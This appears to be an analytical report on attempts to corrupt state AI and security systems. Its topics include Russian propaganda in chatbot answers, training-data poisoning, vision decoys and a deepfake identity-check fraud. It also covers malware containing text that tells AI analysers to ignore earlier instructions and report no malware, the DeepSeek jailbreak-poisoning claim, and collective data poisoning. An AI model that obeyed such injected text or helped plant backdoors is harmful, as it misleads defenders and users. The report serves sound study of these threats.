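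The largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), is the least alarming about secret operations. It was produced by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, which is accredited by NATO but sits outside its command structure. The study analysed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews in connection with Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states owned or influenced appeared in 34.6 percent of answers to questions asked in Russian, 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian.

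The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of those citations (44 of 4,531, according to *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*, a Defence24 article on the study). The assistants far more often cited the Russian foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik, a Russian copy of Wikipedia and long-established Russian-language websites. Most of the answers were factual, and citing the foreign ministry may be proper in an answer about its position. But of 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media, only 42 named the outlet in the main text.

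Two months earlier, the centre's director, Jānis Sārts, had told the Latvian magazine *Ir* that somebody had most likely poisoned the models deliberately. According to bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на* (2026), one of his reasons was that a test in another country had not produced similar results. But the published study found a similar pattern in Sweden, where 20.9 percent of answers in Russian cited such sources, compared with at most 0.6 percent in the other languages tested. It also found that exposure in Latvia did not rise as the election approached, although a campaign timed to influence voters would probably have raised it. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the way the assistants find and choose sources explains most of the difference between languages. The centre exists partly to counter Russian influence, so it had little to gain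 from this conclusion, which makes the conclusion more credible.

Their results don't fit the data-void explanation very well either. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where chatbots had plenty of other sources to cite. Data voids may explain why chatbots repeat obscure falsehoods, but the language of the question explains why they cite Russian institutions on familiar subjects. The wording of the question also affected citations. When it was about discrimination against Russian speakers, 80 percent of answers cited at least one hostile-state source, compared with 56.7 percent for a neutral question about minority-language rights. ISD had earlier found that questions biased in Russia's favour also led to more citations of Russian state-attributed sources in five other languages.

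| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025 | False stories from the Pravda network, at least one of them with a leading question | Falsehood repeated | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | A mix of well-known and obscure claims | Falsehood supported | 5% |
| ISD | The war in Ukraine, in five languages | Russian state-attributed source cited | Almost 20% |
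| Demos, 2026 | Lurid claims from one sanctioned outlet | Claim endorsed or treated as legitimate | 16.6% |
| GDI, 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Claim repeated, with or without a warning | About 70% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, 2026 | The Latvian election, asked in Russian | Hostile-state source cited | 34.6% |

None of these figures measures the share of ordinary conversations in which a user meets propaganda. The American Sunlight Project tried to estimate users' exposure and arrived at 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month in the European Union. It multiplied survey figures on the use of chatbots for news by Ukraine's popularity as a search topic, an assumed number of answers per visit and a rate of Russian influence. The audits produced conflicting figures for that rate. For comparison, NDR's journalists found the Pravda network among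 the sources for 2 of 30 queries.

Several audits found chatbots repeating false claims and citing propaganda pages they had found while answering, so the effect of such pages counts as demonstrated on the scale set out earlier. It is still unknown how often this happens to real users and how much of the material was written for machines.

### In the model or on the page

Almost all of these audits tested chatbots that search the web. A page found by searching is an input, like the captured ledger, and stops influencing answers once the search tool no longer returns it, whereas text in the training data can influence answers until the developer retrains the model. Both could lead a chatbot to repeat the same falsehood, so an auditor has to turn search off and ask again to tell them apart. News reports often omit this distinction, as NewsGuard did when it wrote that 3.6 million articles were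 now "incorporated in the outputs" of Western systems.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provides separate evidence that the material has reached training data. It reports an audit of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers draw on for training data. The archive contained pages from the Pravda network, the Russian state broadcaster RT and Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. When given suitable prompts, a major model with public parameters reproduced some of this content almost word for word, so it had learned that content.

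Developers filter the archive before they train on it, but the filters miss some contaminated documents. In *The Digital Poisoners*, a personal blog, Brandizzi searched Nemotron, a curated training set from the chip company Nvidia. The part labelled low-quality had 2 contaminated documents per million. The part labelled high-quality had 30 per million, or about 22,000 in all. Quality filters select fluent, well-formed text, so they can let through false news articles that are well written.

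That is far more than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, a comparison news reports on the network often make. But those documents relied on a rare trigger, whereas a false story about Ukraine competes with all the other training data about Ukraine. A model can also memorise an article and recite it when prompted without treating it as true. DFRLab's finding therefore proves that the training data was contaminated, but not that this changed the model's ordinary answers.

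Openly published state media may matter more than the covert Pravda network here too. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million articles by state-controlled outlets from FineWeb, a widely used collection of filtered web text. At 3.6 million articles a year, the Pravda network would need more than thirty years to publish that many. State-controlled outlets publish a great deal in many languages for free, while some independent newspapers charge for access.

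*TildeOpen LLM* reports removing the Pravda sites and domains under EU sanctions from the model's training data. It also reports filtering Russian-language text by topic, because most of it comes from Russia's legal environment. To its developers' knowledge, as of March 2026, nobody had done this for a language model before. The grade for training data is "attempt documented". Contamination is certain, but its effect is uncertain, and the only evidence of even an attempt is leaked papers and an inference from web design.

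### An analyst's questions

Armed forces increasingly use the same commercial models as the public. The Pentagon offers several through a platform called GenAI.mil, according to an article in the trade publication ExecutiveGov that also advertises its sister organisation's conference. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report that calls for more government action, cites a survey in which 64 percent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

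No published audit has tested a military deployment, but an intelligence analyst's ordinary work resembles the conditions under which chatbots did worst. Analysts ask about small places that newspapers ignore, often in the opponent's language, and often about events that only the opponent has reported. A military analyst might routinely ask "Did Russia take control of Volnoye?", but few other people would. An average over ordinary users could therefore look harmless even if the figure for analysts was high.

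An analyst has better sources than the open web and knows that the Russian defence ministry makes false claims. The risk is greater when the model merges many documents into one assessment and drops the attribution, as happened in 731 of the 773 answers in the Latvian study.

### Tyres, decoys and a borrowed face

In 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres laid across the wings and bodies of Russian long-range bombers at Engels air base. Many observers first took them for improvised armour against small drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave another explanation at a public event in Washington. She said many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aeroplane with tyres on top of its wings.

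The explanation makes sense, because some missiles compare the view ahead with a stored picture of the target, and tyres break up its outline. Moore's command also used such models and was well placed to know how they failed. But she was describing the effect of tyres on models in general, and didn't report test results or say that a particular missile had missed because of them. Russia has not explained the tyres, which may protect against both drones and image recognition.

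In June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked bombers on several Russian airfields, and Ukraine's own footage shows tyres on some of the aircraft they hit. The attack is weak evidence about whether tyres fool image recognition, since pilots guided the drones by video and Ukrainian officials described the software as an aid. The method is limited because a person can still recognise a bomber covered in tyres. If Moore is right about their purpose, the tyres are a documented attempt to fool image recognition, but their effect on a weapon in use is unknown.

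Decoys raise a similar difficulty. Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn Russian cruise missiles. The account is plausible, though Ukraine had an interest in making its enemy look foolish. But the decoys fooled people rather than an automated system. Russian drone operators mistook the copies for launchers and passed on their positions, and the missiles flew to those coordinates.

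We can say that a decoy deceived a machine only if we know that software chose the target. Both sides now use drones that can lock on to an object in the last stretch of flight, after a pilot has selected it. A video of a weapon hitting a dummy, whether in Ukraine or in the 2026 war with Iran, doesn't show whether a person or software chose the target. Decoys have been shown to affect how people choose targets. It is reasonable to expect that they also affect weapons that recognise targets by themselves, but this can seldom be checked from public information.

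Criminals achieved the clearest success against an official system. Chinese media reported in 2021 that Shanghai prosecutors had charged two men with running a fake tax invoice business. The men had bought other people's portraits and identity details. They turned the portraits into short videos of faces making the movements required by the tax authority's identity check, then used an altered phone to submit the videos in place of live footage. The system accepted the faces, and the men issued invoices worth hundreds of millions of yuan through shell companies.

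The case demonstrates the effect, and the source is fairly trustworthy on this point. Prosecutors like to announce solved cases, but they gain nothing from admitting that a government system accepted false faces. The attackers didn't need to calculate a pattern or know anything about the model, which compared the faces correctly. The weakness was the assumption that the picture came from the phone's camera. A checkpoint camera that the police own and guard is harder to bypass in this way than a phone in the attacker's hand.

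### Text addressed to the analyser

Security companies use language models to read suspicious programs and judge whether they are harmful. Some malware writers have begun adding text to their programs to manipulate these models. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a malicious program that contained English text telling any AI system examining the code to disregard its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. The text did nothing when the program ran.

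Check Point tried the sample on two OpenAI models, and neither followed its instructions. The program seemed more like an unfinished experiment than a working tool. Later in 2025, Koi Security found a harmful package in a public library of JavaScript code. The package contained a sentence stating that the code was legitimate and had passed its tests. There is no public evidence that this sentence misled a scanner.

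Both companies sell protection against such threats, so they benefit from the attention. But outsiders can inspect the samples, and the purpose is unusually clear, because text addressed to an AI analyser has no other use. These are documented attempts, and in the one published test the attempt failed. An attacker loses little by failing, since the sentence takes a minute to write and the malware works just as well with it. The sentence may help the defender, because legitimate software has no reason to contain one.

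### The DeepSeek claim

The best-known claim of a successful attack on training data concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported in *Poison in the Pipeline* that a short prompt made the model drop its safety restrictions while it had no internet connection. Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of a person who publishes jailbreaks, texts that get models to ignore their restrictions. The prompt named Pliny and asked the model to behave like the models Pliny had "liberated".

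Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Pliny's public code repositories, which held jailbreaks for more than 25 models, and that the model had learned to break its own rules. They also pointed to a July 2024 discussion, about six months before R1 appeared, in which another participant, Dominick Romano, predicted that material planted in public datasets would take about six months to show up in new models.

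The only evidence is the model's behaviour. Figueroa and Pliny had no access to DeepSeek's training data, and the step they label "confirmation" is a post by Figueroa on X presenting the same results. Other explanations fit equally well. R1 could have learned who Pliny was from news articles and social media. Its safeguards might also have already been so weak that asking it to play an unrestricted model was enough to bypass them.

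Repeating the prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's would have been a simple control. If R1 had complied just as readily, the repositories would not have been the cause. If it had complied only with the real name, that would have shown that R1 had learned something about Pliny, but not where it had learned it. To establish the source, someone would need to find the repositories in the training data, or train a similar model without them and compare the two.

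It is also doubtful that anyone meant to poison R1. Pliny had published the jailbreaks openly for people to use, and the prediction about planted data came from somebody else. If R1 did learn from the jailbreaks, the cause may have been careless data collection by DeepSeek rather than an attack. Both authors also had something to gain. The post appeared on the website of 0DIN, which runs a reward programme for AI vulnerabilities and sells a security scanner, and its co-author owned the repositories that supposedly poisoned R1.

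Later writing has nevertheless treated the claim as fact. Banerjee and Aarne state that Pliny "successfully backdoored" the model, and cite this as their evidence that such attacks already happen in the wild. Their only source is the post by Figueroa and Pliny, so the claim should be graded as unverified. It could still be true, since the experiment by Souly and colleagues shows that such an attack is possible, but that isn't evidence that this one happened.

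### What the record can support

There are seven cases here, counting propaganda in search results separately from propaganda in training data. Five involve inputs: the retrieved web pages, the tyres, the decoys, the borrowed faces and the text in malware. The other two involve training data, and neither has been shown to affect how a model behaves. The Chinese identity check is the only official system among them that demonstrably accepted a false input, and the men who deceived it did so for money.

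This is unsurprising, since changing an input is quicker than poisoning web text and easier to aim. The methods in the five input cases were also simple, and none involved a calculated adversarial example.

But we can't infer how common each kind of attack is from seven cases that happened to become public. Anyone with access to satellite pictures can see tyres on a bomber, while a poisoned training set looks like any other. An armed force that discovered a backdoor in its targeting software would have good reason to keep quiet, to avoid embarrassment and to keep the enemy from learning of the discovery. The attacker would keep quiet for as long as the backdoor worked. Successful concealment may also leave no record on either side.

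Secrecy can hide failed attacks as easily as successful ones. An intelligence service that spent years trying to poison a rival's models and failed would not publish that either. So the lack of a confirmed training-data attack on a state's security system is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, and it is not evidence that they are common.

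## Can a population change what the state's systems see and learn?

Ordinary people can affect a security system without planning to. A system that monitors a whole population takes its inputs, and often its training data, from that population, so its results change when people change how they talk, dress or travel. People can also coordinate such changes deliberately, but this is harder because many people have to agree and they need some knowledge of how the state labels its data.

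### One threshold for a million people

A system that searches a population for dissidents scores each person, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as a threat. If the state lowers the threshold, it catches more of its real opponents but also harasses more innocent people, some of whom then turn against it. Raising the threshold means it harasses fewer innocent people but misses more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

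In their example of a million people with ten real threats among them, a system that is right 99 percent of the time flags about 10 threats (10 × 0.99 = 9.9) and about 10,000 innocent people (999,990 × 0.01). Only about one flag in a thousand points to a real threat. If the police raise the threshold until the system wrongly flags only one innocent person in 10,000, about 100 false flags remain, which a small team could check. But if the higher threshold also halves the detection rate, about five of the ten threats go unnoticed.

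This dilemma can be made much less severe, although Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better technology cannot remove it. Any threshold trades one error against the other, but a system that was right about 99.999 percent of innocent people would raise only about ten false flags alongside its ten true ones. The police also seldom need to search everybody. If other information narrows the million to 1,000 people, including all ten threats, the original system raises 9.9 true flags and 9.9 false ones. Anastasopoulos and Lian partly agree, since they consider AI much better at confirming the identity of a known suspect than at finding unknown ones among millions.

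The dilemma also constrains a government only if it minds punishing innocent people. A state that treats a whole minority as suspect can set its threshold as low as it likes. In Xinjiang in western China, the authorities have used biometric data, phone tracking and risk scores against the Uyghur population on a scale that Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, call previously unimaginable.

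If the state does care about false flags, people's reactions to surveillance make its position worse. Suppose the police treat a phone left at home on the day of a demonstration as a sign of risk. Then 20,000 people with nothing to hide start leaving their phones at home because they dislike being followed. If the system flags them all, it now has 30,000 false flags instead of 10,000, and an organiser who left her phone at home is harder to find among them. Retraining the system would teach it to give that sign less weight, which also helps her. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe Chinese citizens who wear masks, write in code and move from public posts to private chats. They connect this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

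There is less evidence that the dilemma drives what governments do. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens its controls, provokes a backlash and abruptly loosens them. Their main case is China's Health Code. In November 2022, people protested in many cities against the pandemic restrictions, and on 7 December the government announced the broadest easing since the pandemic began. The episode is weak evidence about systems designed to identify opponents, because the codes were supposed to track infection rather than dissent and the government was also under economic strain.

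### What people leave unsaid

Under surveillance, many people also pretend to be content. The economist Timur Kuran named this preference falsification: people feign loyalty in public while privately holding grievances. Suppose 30 percent of a city resents the government and one in ten of those people complains online. A program that counts complainers will put discontent at 3 percent. After a wave of arrests, only one in thirty still complains, and the program's estimate falls to 1 percent, although resentment may have grown in the meantime. (Officials who adjust the figures before passing them up can distort them further.)

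In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) describe how such distortions spread between countries. Censorship and propaganda make data from authoritarian states more uniform, which can influence AI that developers in democracies build with it. Data from democracies also flows to authoritarian states, where it is valuable to governments that use AI for repression.

Eddie Yang, a political scientist, tested part of this on Chinese censorship. According to Farrell's (2023) *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises.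 Censors most need the system during a crisis, which is also when people start writing things they had kept out of the training data.

More data of the same kind barely helped, because millions of cautious posts do not contain the words people use when they stop being cautious. Adding posts by Chinese-language Twitter users led to an improvement that Farrell describes as significant. So Chinese speakers who discuss politics freely abroad can make the censor at home more accurate without knowing it.

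The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the same shortage of examples and adds that users keep inventing homophones, euphemisms and puns to get past the filters. It compares the result to face recognition trained on an unbalanced set of faces. It expects authoritarian governments to turn to posts from platforms such as X and Facebook.

Yang's findings may apply less well to newer systems. His experiment was already circulating in 2023, and language models that use web text from many countries have probably been trained on a good deal of uncensored Chinese. The problem also mainly affects systems that judge what people say or think, since a camera that compares faces doesn't depend on people's candour.

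Evidence from cameras is less encouraging for protesters. ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China’s Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control* summarises research by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that unrest in a Chinese region led local police and other agencies to buy more face-recognition technology. They describe a cycle in which the technology suppresses dissent and the purchases stimulate further innovation.

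Carrozza and colleagues agree that surveillance has made it much harder to organise anonymously in China, but note that recorded incidents of dissent have continued to rise. Many protests concern unpaid wages, seized land or pollution, and people still have those grievances after a filter deletes their posts. Both findings can be true, since there might have been even more protests without the cameras. The Chinese state also has neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, which can learn some of what people no longer write online.

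### How many people it takes to plant a signal

None of the people in Yang's data had agreed to confuse the censor. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, asked what a group could achieve if its members did coordinate, and how large it would have to be. Their example was freelancers on a job platform, but the same mathematics applies to dissidents.

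A collective supplies a fraction α of the data that a system learns from. Its members add a signal to their records, such as a mark or an unusual phrase, and attach a label of their choice. If P₀ is the distribution of ordinary records and P* that of the altered ones, the system learns from the mixture

P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀.

The collective succeeds if the trained system later gives the chosen label to a record that carries the signal. How easy this is depends on ξ, the fraction of ordinary records that already look as if they carry it. For an ideal learner, which knows the mixture exactly and always picks the most probable label, *Performative Prediction* (2023) states the bound on the success rate S in a simple form:

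S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ.

Suppose a city's system learns from a million records of passers-by, each with the label "ignore" or "stop". A collective supplies 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, all showing a green ribbon and all labelled "ignore". Among the other 990,000 records, 0.1 percent, or 990, happen to show a green ribbon too. Then

S ≥ 1 − 99 × 0.001 = 0.901,

so the system will ignore at least about 90 percent of people who put on the ribbon. The learner goes by the majority label among records that look alike. In the worst case, all 990 outsiders carry the label "stop" and are spread so that each cancels out one of the collective's records. That would spoil 990 of the 10,000, or 9.9 percent, and leave the rest.

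The size the collective needs depends on how rare its signal is. If only one outsider in 100,000 wore a green ribbon, 100 records in the million would give the same 90 percent guarantee. The trigger in the experiment by Souly and colleagues was also rare, which probably helped in the same way. But if the share of outsiders who wear the ribbon is as large as the collective's share of the data, the bound guarantees almost nothing.

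The full theorem by Hardt and colleagues allows for the fact that real systems aren't ideal. If the learner's estimates of the label probabilities can be off by up to ε, the amount subtracted from 1 grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.1, the guarantee drops from 90 to about 88 percent.

Hardt and colleagues also tested the idea on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés, using a language model that tagged each one with up to ten computing skills. They inserted a rare type of dash after every twentieth word and changed the label to a target skill. The model then reliably assigned that skill to any résumé with the dashes, even when the collective had altered fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. Longer training made the model easier to steer, as the theory predicts, so training it more thoroughly would not have protected the developer.

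### When the police write the labels

In the ribbon example, the 10,000 passers-by chose their own label. In security work, police officers or analysts almost always do that.

Hardt and colleagues have a weaker result for collectives that cannot change labels. Only members whose records already have the desired label add the signal. The guarantee then also depends on p, the lowest probability with which any kind of ordinary record gets that label. For an ideal learner, the bound becomes

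S(α) > 1 − ((1 − p) / (pα)) × ξ.

If p is 0.1 and everything else stays the same, the guarantee falls from 90 percent to 10 percent. To get back to 90 percent, the collective would have to supply 9 percent of the data, or 90,000 records. For a person whose other features almost always lead to the label "stop", p is close to zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The ribbon might therefore help someone the system rates as slightly suspicious, but it isn't guaranteed to help the organiser on the watchlist.

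The résumé experiment confirmed the difference. When the team altered only the text, the collective needed about 10 percent of the résumés that already had the target skill to make the model list that skill among its predictions, and it could not reliably make the skill the top prediction. Assigning random labels to some of the training data made the collective's task much easier, because it weakened the evidence against the collective's signal. A police force with careless records may be easier to influence for the same reason.

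If the police find out what the ribbon means, they can label every record that has it "stop". The system can learn a rare signal as easily with that label as with the other, so the collective would have helped train it to find their own members. The police can also delete the ribbon records before training, or keep using last year's model. The mathematics assumes a learner that trains on the data unaltered. A company with millions of users may roughly do this, but a security agency that suspects manipulation has good reason not to.

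Even a successful signal helps a collective only to the extent that decisions depend on it. *Performative Prediction* accounts for this in a formula for a collective's earnings on a platform. The average gain is at least S(α) × β, where β is how much a favourable prediction changes the outcome. At a checkpoint where the guard searches every car whatever the screen shows, β would be close to zero.

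The collective must also persuade people to join, although those who stay out may benefit anyway. Hardt and colleagues suppose that outsiders get a fraction γ of the benefit and that joining costs c. Joining is then worthwhile only if

S(α) × (1 − γ) > c.

With a success rate of 0.9 and γ at 0.5, a member gains 0.45 more than an outsider. A freelancer might need only a few minutes of editing to get that gain, while a person who wears an opposition signal in front of police cameras may be arrested. If anyone can put on a ribbon once the system has learned to ignore it, γ is close to 1, and there is almost no selfish reason to be among the first. Political movements do attract people who take risks for others, which this formula leaves out.

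### Mistakes, rivals and added noise

The original model assumes one disciplined group. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that members' mistakes weaken a collective, particularly mistakes in the labels. A larger group may therefore do worse than a smaller one that coordinates better. In the ribbon example, if only half of the 10,000 members follow the instructions and the other half look like everyone else, the guarantee drops from 90 to 80 percent. If only a quarter follow them, it drops to 60 percent.

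Several groups can also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) gives a first theoretical account of this and finds that overlapping signals and conflicting goals reduce success. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) adds bounds for groups that know only part of what the others are doing, and tests the bounds on synthetic and US Census data. A government could be a rival group. If it sent 5,000 of its own people past the cameras in green ribbons and labelled them "stop", the original guarantee would fall to about 40 percent.

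*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) describes how members of a collective can pool their data to estimate in advance whether their plan will work. It suggests that larger platforms may be more vulnerable, presumably because a group that makes up the same share of users has more members there and can make better estimates. Pooling data would be dangerous for dissidents, because the pool would also be a list of participants.

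*Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies systems trained with differential privacy, a method that adds noise and limits how much any one record can affect the model. This training makes collective action harder because it also limits the effect of each participant's records. Two ways of protecting citizens therefore conflict. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, recommends differential privacy because it makes mass surveillance less rewarding, but a state that adopted it would also make its systems harder for the public to steer.

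All of this work is about commercial platforms, public datasets or simulations. It shows that small groups can have a large influence under specific conditions. The most important condition is some control over the labels, which people under surveillance usually lack.

### Flooding the reviewers

People can also influence a system by flooding it with more than its operators can handle. This doesn't require access to training or control over labels.

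Suppose a police force collects tips through an app, and its reviewers can read 500 reports a day. On a normal day 400 reports arrive, four of them genuine, and the reviewers read them all. Then an opposition campaign sends in false reports until the total reaches 5,000. If the reviewers pick reports at random, each has a 500 in 5,000, or 10 percent, chance of being read. On average they read

4 × 0.1 = 0.4

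of the genuine reports, and on about two days out of three they read none.

The police can rank reports by source instead of picking them at random. Suppose 300 of the 5,000 reports, including three of the four genuine ones, come from people whose earlier tips were accurate. The reviewers read those 300 first and then have time for 200 of the remaining 4,700. On average they read just over three genuine reports, so the flood makes them miss about one a day instead of 3.6.

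This defence also puts reports from first-time users and anonymous witnesses in the pile that hardly anyone reads. If the police ask users to prove their identity, they will get rid of many false reports but also frighten off some genuine informants. Flooders can also build up a good record with accurate but trivial tips before they start lying.

Software could also sort the reports before people review them. A filter that was right 99 percent of the time would pass about 50 of the 4,996 false reports and nearly all of the four genuine ones, and the reviewers could easily read those. The base rates that made the search for dissidents fail matter much less here, because the filter sorts 5,000 reports instead of a million people. To fully occupy the reviewers again, the flooders would need to get about one in ten of their reports past the filter. Language models reduce the work of writing convincing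 reports, but they also reduce the work of reading them, and which side gains more is an open question.

Once the police have identified the false reports, they can use them as several thousand labelled examples to train a better filter. A flood of false reports therefore works best as a surprise, for instance on the day of a demonstration.

Something similar has happened on civilian systems. Hardt and colleagues cite a case in which individuals created bots to influence navigation systems that rely on user reports. They also mention social media users who share screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, so that the platform's algorithm doesn't count the attention and promote the original. These users withhold a signal that the system would have learned from, so they don't need false data.

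### Masks, lasers and blank paper

The best-known protest tactics change only what a camera sees at that moment. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers to frustrate surveillance cameras, and activists in Russia painted their faces with "dazzle" patterns to confuse face recognition. These are documented attempts on the scale used for the earlier cases. Their effect on recognition software is unknown, because an outsider can't tell whether the police failed to identify a masked protester or identified her and waited to act.

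Only the face paint specifically targets software. Masks and umbrellas are ordinary concealment, and pointing a laser at a lens is an attempt to disable the camera.

The protection a mask gives depends on how many other people wear one, unlike the protection from face paint on one activist. Suppose every organiser wears a mask. If 1 percent of other people do, seeing a mask multiplies the odds that its wearer is an organiser by 100. If 80 percent do, it multiplies the odds by only 1.25, and the mask is nearly worthless as evidence. People who have no need to hide can therefore protect those who do by wearing masks too. This needs no computer and also works against human observers.

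In November 2022, protesters in China got around text filters by holding up blank sheets of paper, which had no forbidden words to match. Anastasopoulos and Lian think this made the protests harder to suppress. But it did not make the protesters anonymous, and the authorities later detained or pressured some of them. Once blank paper stood for protest, censors could also search for pictures of it.

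In some places people can challenge the system in court instead of deceiving it. Nikolay Glukhin, the solo protester whom the Moscow metro's cameras identified in 2019, took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights and in 2023 won a ruling that mass face recognition without strict legal safeguards violates the right to privacy. Russia had stopped recognising the court the year before, so the ruling is more useful to people in countries that still recognise it.

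### Who benefits and who gets hurt

Researchers in adversarial machine learning usually take the side of the system's owner and call anyone who interferes an attacker. When the owner is a government that watches its critics, that word prejudges a political question. Hardt and colleagues cite *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), by Kendra Albert and co-authors, as one of only a handful of works in the field that discuss its politics. They call their own approach "decidedly not adversarial" because people who coordinate their data are pursuing legitimate interests.

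Barez and colleagues go further and want researchers to build such tools for the public. They argue that even small defensive advances matter because authoritarian governments already have far more power than their citizens. They also argue that courts often act months after the police have deployed a system. Their proposals include phone software that scrambles faces in real time, wearable patterns, and programs that disguise a person's internet traffic. The case for these tools is strongest where people never consented to surveillance and have no court to appeal to.

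Barez and colleagues also warn that the tools stop working when the state updates its models, that platforms may ban the tools, and that each side has to keep catching up with the other. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that governments usually have far more resources than dissidents.

These campaigns can also hurt other people. A campaign that makes a system less accurate does not control which errors the system makes, and some of the extra false flags will fall on people who took no part. False reports are worse if they name real people, because the police may then visit a stranger. In the flooding example, 3.6 genuine reports a day went unread, and any of them might have been about a child in danger. A movement that claims to protect the public would find it hard to defend those unread reports, unless the app collected only tips about protesters.

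Concealment is easier to justify, because wearing a mask or leaving a phone at home rarely harms a bystander. But criminals can use the same methods, like the men who fooled the Chinese tax authority's identity check. Anyone who distributes software to hide organisers' faces from cameras can't stop burglars from using it too. This objection isn't decisive, since it also applies to locks and encrypted messages, which most democracies allow, but it is stronger against a tool whose only function is to defeat identification.

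Participants take the greatest risk. A false report sent from a registered phone can be traced to its sender, and a distinctive pattern that no longer works draws attention to the person wearing it. Because the police don't announce when they update a model, the wearer may not learn that the pattern has stopped working until they arrest her.

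## Can insiders and suppliers corrupt the system?

Outsiders have to get false records into someone else's dataset or guess which model a camera uses, but people who work on the system can skip these steps. They already have some of a white-box attacker's knowledge and, more importantly, permission to make changes. A clerk at the agency that runs the checkpoint may be able to delete the organiser's portrait from the watchlist faster than an outsider could print a shirt designed to fool the camera.

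The insider's main weakness is that this permission makes them easier to trace. Anybody can walk past a camera, but if only six people can edit the watchlist, an investigator who finds the change has six suspects.

### From the clerk to the control room

Officials who supply records control what the system treats as fact. An officer can enter an arrest that had no lawful basis or leave out one that did. The model then works from false information, and an ordinary accuracy test won't detect the problem because it relies on the same records. The officer is usually caught when a hospital log or court file contradicts the record.

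Unlike people under surveillance, who usually can't control how training data is labeled, the workers who label it can, but false labels leave a statistical trace. Suppose a worker labels 5,000 photographs, makes honest mistakes in 2 percent of them and deliberately mislabels another 250. If a colleague relabels every tenth photograph, the two will disagree on about 35, compared with about 10 for an honest worker. If the 25 extra disagreements all involve the same face, a supervisor has good reason to investigate.

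Engineers choose the data, run the training and install the model, so they can plant a backdoor or replace the model. Well-run teams keep a history of changes to code and data and a copy of each released version. An investigator can see who changed what, and can retrain from the recorded data to check whether the suspicious behaviour returns. If one person both writes and approves a change, the history still shows it, but nobody else has reviewed it.

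A vendor can do all of this before the agency receives the product, and to every customer at once. The vendor keeps the evidence of how it happened, while the agency may be able to examine only how the product behaves. The vendor needn't be a willing participant. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had broken into SolarWinds, an American software company, and hidden malicious code in an update that thousands of customers, including US government departments, installed. That was ordinary software, but agencies buy models through similar channels.

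Operators who set thresholds can corrupt the system without any knowledge of machine learning. If a supervisor at the checkpoint raises the score required for a match, the organiser may get through. The settings log records the change, and a sudden drop in daily alerts, say from 40 to 12, also reveals it. An operator can also leave the threshold alone and ignore the alert, as the police in Belgrade pretended not to hear their order. This leaves an alert with no stop recorded against it.

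### Officials who falsify the record

Government officials carried out the best-known falsification of an automated control system. In April 2022, several rural banks in Henan province, China, froze customers' deposits. In June, depositors who travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money found that their health codes had turned red, although they were not infected.

On 22 June the city's disciplinary commission confirmed that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had come to Zhengzhou, and the other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a Zhengzhou location code that somebody sent them. The commission punished five officials and blamed two of them for acting without authority. That account suited their superiors, and outsiders can't check whether the order came from higher up.

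The software enforced whatever colour officials assigned, so nobody had to deceive it. The falsification was easy to notice because the red codes contradicted people's test results and singled out customers of the same few banks. It also did not stop the protests for long, as a large crowd of depositors gathered in Zhengzhou on 10 July. An official who sympathised with the depositors could in principle have used the same access to turn red codes green.

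Police records can be false without anyone meaning to mislead a model. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will occur or who will be involved. All 13 had also been under official investigation or court supervision for unlawful police practices. In nine, the study found signs that records from the period of unlawful policing could have been fed into the software. Because the study relied on public documents, it shows that contamination was likely but doesn't measure how much any forecast changed as a result.

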